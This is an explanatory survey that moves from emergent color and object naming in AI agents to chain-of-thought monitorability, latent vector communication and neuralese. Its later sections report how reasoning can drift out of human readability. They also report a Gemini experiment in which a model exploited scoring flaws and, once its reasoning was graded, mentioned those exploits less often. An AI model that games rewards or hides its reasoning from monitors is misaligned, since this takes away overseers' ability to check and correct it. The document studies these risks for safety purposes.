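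These agents' names are still far from matching English. The researchers suspect that the agents form human-like categories for typical objects and odd ones for unusual objects. To test this, they took 69 common names and the 15 photographs most strongly associated with each. On this set, the NID fell from 0.55 to 0.45.

The drop in NID may not mean that the agents' categories were better for typical objects. The researchers chose photographs on which people agreed most, and disagreement among speakers raises NID, so the score could have fallen even if the categories were no better. Using gNID, which corrects for such disagreement, would help separate the two explanations.

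It is also unclear how much human knowledge the agents received through the vision network. The network learned from photographs with category labels, so its output may already group objects as people do. Gualdoni and colleagues reply that the labels are coarser than the names in ManyNames, and that most of their agents developed names unlike English ones despite using this network. The second finding shows that the network isn't enough to produce human-like names, but not that such names would appear without it. The network plays a similar role to CIELAB in the color experiments. The researchers plan to try other visual features.

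### Translating without paired examples

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translated longer messages without paired examples. Their speaker described each photograph with six symbols from a set of 64, and the listener picked the target from ten candidates. The translator then received a collection of the agents' messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no information about which message matched which caption.

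The method comes from research on translating between human languages. The researchers took a language model already trained on English and trained it further on the agents' messages. The model then learned to translate text into the other language and back so that the result matched the original. It also learned to restore damaged text, which helps it produce well-formed output.

The researchers scored the translations against captions that people had written for the same photographs. They used BLEU, which measures overlapping sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100. Average scores ranged from 6.1 to 9.2, depending on the game the agents had trained on. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The same system scored 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions into English, although it had fewer captions to learn from.

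Another score, based on a model called CLIP, measures how well a text fits an image. The best translations averaged 0.19, compared with 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' meaningless messages and 0.29 for captions written by people. That is less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human one. The translations usually identified the main objects, but missed details and sometimes added things that weren't in the photograph, in one case a mouse.

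Such inventions are a particular risk with a translator trained to write fluent captions, because it can produce a plausible sentence even when it mistranslates the message. A reader who can't see the photograph can't detect the error. The linear map of Tucker and colleagues can also be wrong, but it doesn't add details of its own.

The method also relies on shared information, even though it uses no paired examples. The captions describe the same collection of photographs that the agents saw, so the translator learns in advance what kinds of things the messages are likely to be about. Translation would be harder if the agents' subject matter were unknown.

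The agents' task affected how well their messages translated. BLEU was highest, at 9.2, when the distractors came from different categories, and lowest, at 6.1, when they came from the same broad group as the target, such as a cow when the target was a giraffe. When every candidate belonged to the target's category, the score was 7.4 and the agents used the fewest symbols. Levy and colleagues suspect that these agents relied on simple visual features such as the angle or the background. If so, a translator trained on captions would tend to describe the giraffe when the message was about the background.

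Separate training runs also seem to have produced different codes. The translator's scores on the same photographs were uncorrelated between runs, even when the game was the same. This evidence is indirect because the scores measure the translations, not the codes, but it suggests that each new pair of agents would need its own translator.

Levy and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether a translation preserves a message's content. The translator would turn the message into English and back into the agents' code, and the original listener would try to find the photograph from the result. If this succeeded as often as with the original message, the English version would have kept the information the listener needed. The test would also need human readers, because a translator could encode details in odd word choices that mean nothing to a person.

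## What color naming implies for translating advanced AI messages

The translation experiments used short messages about everyday photographs. Advanced AI systems may produce much longer messages about software, scientific problems or plans. Color naming gives some reason to hope that people could translate those too, but the experiments support some parts of that hope better than others.

### The hopeful argument

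The argument has three steps:

1. Agents that have to succeed at a task develop efficient codes.
2. Efficient codes share human categories.
3. People can translate codes that share their categories.

The first step works only if the task rewards what accuracy measures, which is true of the color games but not of keeping a car straight. A system with many tasks may still need a code that preserves most distinctions, as Tucker and colleagues suggest, but nobody has tested this with color words.

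The second step is false as it stands, because 38 percent of Carlsson and colleagues' efficient random systems resemble no language in the World Color Survey. For the step to be plausible, the agents would also need a human-like sense of which things are similar and codes with a human level of complexity. Even then, some process, such as transmission between generations, would probably have to favor human-like systems over other efficient ones.

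On the third step, shared categories are neither necessary nor sufficient for translation. If an agent has one word for greens and dark blues, a translator can describe that category in a phrase, even though English has no matching word. Even when the categories match perfectly, a reader still has to work out which symbol stands for which category and how the symbols combine.

### Three kinds of translation

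Translating a code can mean matching its categories with human ones, translating its words using paired examples, or understanding long, structured messages about things people have no words for. The color experiments mostly test how well categories match. A low gNID shows that a good word-for-word translation exists. Tucker and colleagues' map for photographed objects translates words using paired examples, but this was possible only because people could name what was in the photographs.

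Long messages are harder to translate than single color words because there are many more possible messages. Levy and colleagues' agents sent six symbols from a set of 64, which allows about 69 billion different messages. A translator could learn such a code from a modest number of examples if each symbol contributed its own meaning in a regular way, but would need an example of every message if the meaning of each combination were arbitrary. Single-word color games can't show which kind of code agents would develop for longer messages.

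People may be able to translate an AI's message even if they have no words for what it describes. Suppose agents with ultraviolet sensors had a word for a pattern on petals that people can't see. With an ultraviolet camera, people could find out what the word referred to and coin a term for it. They would be unable to translate the message only if they had no independent way to observe what it was about.

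### How current systems differ from the naming games

| Condition | Color-naming games | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually random weights | Training on a vast amount of human text |
| Message | One word | Long text or, in some systems, internal vectors |
| Subject | One visible color | Anything the task involves |
| What researchers know about the intended meaning | The exact color | Often only the resulting answer or action |

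Language models begin with human words and their usual meanings, which is a reason for optimism about translating their messages. But skeptics can point to the last row, where researchers could detect that an agent was using *purple* for green only because they knew which chip it was naming.

Even ordinary words can take on new meanings among language-model agents. Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, placed agents in simulated towns where they worked, voted and built reputations. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the agents used the phrase "The ledger remembers", which nobody had given them, more than 5,000 times as a reminder that others would check the record of what they did. Much of the conversation was hard to follow on first reading, but people could work out what this phrase meant from how the agents used it.

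Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the category game, draws on such cases in *Neuralese in plain English* (2026). He recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions to learn what the words have come to mean.

### Agents that exchange vectors

A language model represents text internally as hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, and uses them to choose each token. When agents communicate in text, only the chosen tokens reach the other agent. Several research groups have removed this restriction:

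- *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes agents that send their final hidden states in place of words. A small trained network adapts these vectors for the receiving model.
- Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, align the sender's hidden states with the receiver's input space without any training. Their method had the best score, or tied for it, in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.
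- Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, have one agent send another just four vectors.

Gazzaev and colleagues also tested whether the receiver used the content of the message. They gave each agent one of the two facts needed to answer a question. The agents answered 80.8 percent of questions correctly with the right message, and 46.8 percent when the researchers substituted a message from a different question. The vectors therefore carried information that mattered for the answer, but the test doesn't show whether a person could translate them.

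Such vectors could carry far more information than a word. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. These figures are only upper limits, however, and agents may use much less than their capacity. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents used fewer than 3 of the 10 bits available to them.

A code far more informative than English can still be translated in principle, but the translations get longer. The English names in the object-naming study convey about 5 bits each, so a 20-bit message would take at least four of them. Judging by Tucker and colleagues' results for object names, a translator can also rely less on such a code being organized like English.

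In the color experiments where a more continuous channel led to less efficient codes, the agents developed their codes together over that channel. Peng and colleagues connect models without training them together, and the vectors they send are the models' existing representations rather than a new language, so the color result doesn't apply directly. The alignment uses an orthogonal transformation, which can rotate or reflect a space but not stretch or bend it. The success of such a simple map suggests that the hidden states keep an orderly relationship to the vectors for ordinary words, which should help a translator. But the reason for sending vectors is that they contain information the chosen words leave out, and a word-by-word translation would lose that information again.

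### Reasoning that never becomes text

Language models can also do more of their reasoning in vectors. Hashim (2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, known as its depth. To go further, it writes intermediate results as text, called a chain of thought, and reads them back as input. "Neuralese" is reasoning that stays in a form people can't read.

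In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a design that runs part of the network repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the method and taking it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems.

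Pachocki also expected reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this. It found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some changes in architecture add to this ability. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence linking this ability to text prediction.

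The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

These results mean that the text can leave out more of the model's reasoning, and even a perfect translation wouldn't recover what the model never wrote. They don't mean that the reasoning it does write has become harder to understand.

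### Does written reasoning stay readable?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why people can read models' written reasoning. On hard tasks, a model has to use text as working memory. And because it learned from human text, it tends to use words as people do. They warn that the second reason could weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, which usually rewards correct answers and not clear explanations. The drifting color words of Zhang and colleagues' agents are a small example of this risk.

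Early evidence from large models was reassuring. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score reasoning text from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Five models averaged 97 to 99.9 percent of the maximum for legibility and 95 to 99 percent for coverage on difficult problems they had solved.

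The legibility score might not detect drift, because a sentence that uses *purple* to mean green is still easy to read. Coverage offers some protection, since a word whose meaning has changed would probably break the chain of steps leading to the answer in a mathematics problem. It offers less when a reader can't check the steps.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a monitor could predict features of a model's behavior from its reasoning. Predictions were generally better when the reasoning was longer. Over two large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make reasoning unreadable, though OpenAI notes that two runs can't rule out that much more training would reduce monitorability.

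Readability also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether the beginnings of 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 stronger models helped weaker models solve the same problems. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh of the 12 for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so good reasoning can also help weaker readers. A person may still understand a text that a small model can't use.

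Pressure to be brief has a clearer effect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a model to shorten its reasoning, and its average score for legibility and coverage combined fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. They then trained it to make its reasoning more informative about its output. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\max\; I(O;Z\mid X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big[\pi(O\mid X,Z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(O\mid X,Z)\big]\le\epsilon$$

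Here $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the written reasoning and $O$ the output. The model is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before this second round of training. The first part rewards reasoning that carries information about the output. The second part limits how much this training can change what the model outputs after a given piece of reasoning.

Both parts matter because mutual information, like gNID, does not depend on which labels are used. If a model swapped the meanings of *add* and *subtract* everywhere, its reasoning would be just as informative but much more misleading. The second part penalizes such a private code. On the science questions, this training recovered 56 percent of the lost score while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the lost score.

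Training can also damage a model's reasoning text by grading it. Google's safety card for Gemini 4, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experiment in which a model sometimes exploited flaws in its scoring. When training graded the reasoning text, the share of these exploits that the text didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without such grading, the model kept mentioning them about as often. OpenAI found no clear damage after accidentally grading some models' reasoning, according to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, but still expects that enough of this grading would cause it.

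Task difficulty for the model explains much of the disagreement between optimists and skeptics. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested whether editing the steps a model had written changed its answer. On problems too long for the models to solve internally, larger models followed the edited steps more consistently, so they were using the text. The study covered models of up to 14 billion parameters and can't show what happens once models can do long chains of steps internally.

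The UK institute's results suggest that this limit is moving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Written reasoning can therefore remain readable on the hardest tasks while AI systems become able to do more of the other tasks without it.

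### Do capable models represent the world alike?

Research outside the naming games gives some reason for optimism. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge, even if their designs or training data differ. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, the idea is that images, text and brain activity all reflect the same world, so systems that model any of them well should end up with a similar structure.

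If the hypothesis is right, converging representations could give people and agents a common measure of similarity for subjects that have no equivalent of CIELAB. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenge the usual measurements of similarity between models, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes their results. Similarity scores can rise simply because models are larger or because researchers combine scores from many layers. Correcting for these effects largely removed the trend toward greater overall similarity. More capable models still agreed more about which items are close neighbors, but not about the distances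 between them. For example, two models might both place *dog* nearest to *wolf* but disagree about how much farther away *truck* is.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the overall trend because of how it handles the best-matching layers. They consider overall convergence an open question and agree that the original evidence came mostly from neighbors.

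A translator would benefit even if humans and the AI agreed only on which concepts are close to each other. If an unfamiliar token lies among the tokens for dogs and horses, it probably refers to an animal. This kind of agreement would help less with a message that depends on exact relationships.

Other critics doubt that convergence extends to reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more alike in how they processed their input than in how they reached a decision. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612, which suggests that part of the similarity comes from their shared design. Gröger and colleagues found this score, among others, unreliable without correction, so the exact gap may not mean much.

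The method of comparison can also determine the result. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that nobody can assess the convergence claim without stating what counts as the same representation. With few examples, a flexible enough linear map can match almost any two spaces, and Tucker and colleagues' map from tokens to English has the same weakness.

Models that resemble one another can also still differ from people. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five language models rate 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. They then tested how well the ratings explained the match between a storyteller's brain activity and that of 22 listeners. Larger models came closer to people, but sizable gaps remained, especially for emotion, social meaning and whether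 something is alive.

All these models learned from material that people wrote, photographed or selected, so their similarity may come from shared human data as well as from a shared world. A stronger test would compare them with a system that learned mostly from its own experience in an environment.

### Translating between models without paired examples

If two models arrange their representations in the same way, a translator might match them without a list of which items correspond. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text encoders, which turn text into vectors. Their system, vec2vec, learns to map vectors from different encoders into a common space and back out.

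For one pair of encoders, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other 99 percent of the time. Without translation, the correct vector ranked about 4,169th in closeness on average. The cosine similarity between the translated and correct vectors was 0.80 (1 would mean the same direction), so the translation was close enough to identify the right text but did not reproduce its vector exactly. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same purpose.

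There are 24 ways to match the ring's four chips in one agent's space with four in another's. Because the ring is evenly spaced, 8 of these matches preserve every distance, so distances alone can't reveal the right one. If all the distances were different, only one match would preserve them. The lopsidedness of real color space, which makes the rotation test work, would therefore also help someone match two agents' color spaces without paired examples.

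This test was a favorable case because both encoders learned from human text and represented the same kind of material. An invented code might cover different subjects or leave out distinctions that an encoder makes. Vec2vec also translates one model's vectors into another's, which a person would still need a way to turn into words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a separate model to translate reasoning into readable text. People would need to check such a model against cases where they know the answer, because translators can make things up, as Levy and colleagues' did when it added a mouse to a photograph that had none.

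### Design choices that could help

The evidence favors having agents communicate in words instead of vectors. A discrete channel discourages needless detail, and people can at least look for patterns in how agents use each word. But the meanings of the words can still change, as the drift in the English color words shows.

Limits on complexity are useful if they apply to each word and not to the whole message. In the color games, such a limit gave the agents' codes a human level of detail. A limit on the length of reasoning instead removes steps that a reader needs. To convey 10 bits, agents could use one symbol from a set of 1,024 or five words of 2 bits each. The longer message is more likely to consist of words that match human categories. OpenAI's 2025 study supports this, since a smaller model that reasons at length can be nearly as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and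 easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax."

Adding listeners helps only if they keep the speaker's words close to human usage. Zhang and colleagues' 30 listeners didn't keep the color words closer to English, probably in part because they adapted to the speaker. A more promising design would include some listeners that know a human language and never change. The limit in Anwar and colleagues' objective similarly ties the meaning of written reasoning to how the model used it before. Nobody has yet tested fixed listeners in the color game, where it would be easy to measure whether they prevent drift.

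Rewarding informative messages as well as success should also help. This made agents' object names more useful for unfamiliar things and restored some of the reasoning that a language model had learned to omit. The reward for reasoning text shouldn't depend on whether the content looks acceptable, given what happened in Google's experiment.

Developers would also have to keep measuring the results. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* recommends that companies track how much each new design increases what a model can do without written reasoning, and have outsiders check the measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for companies to publish, including how natural the reasoning text is. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.
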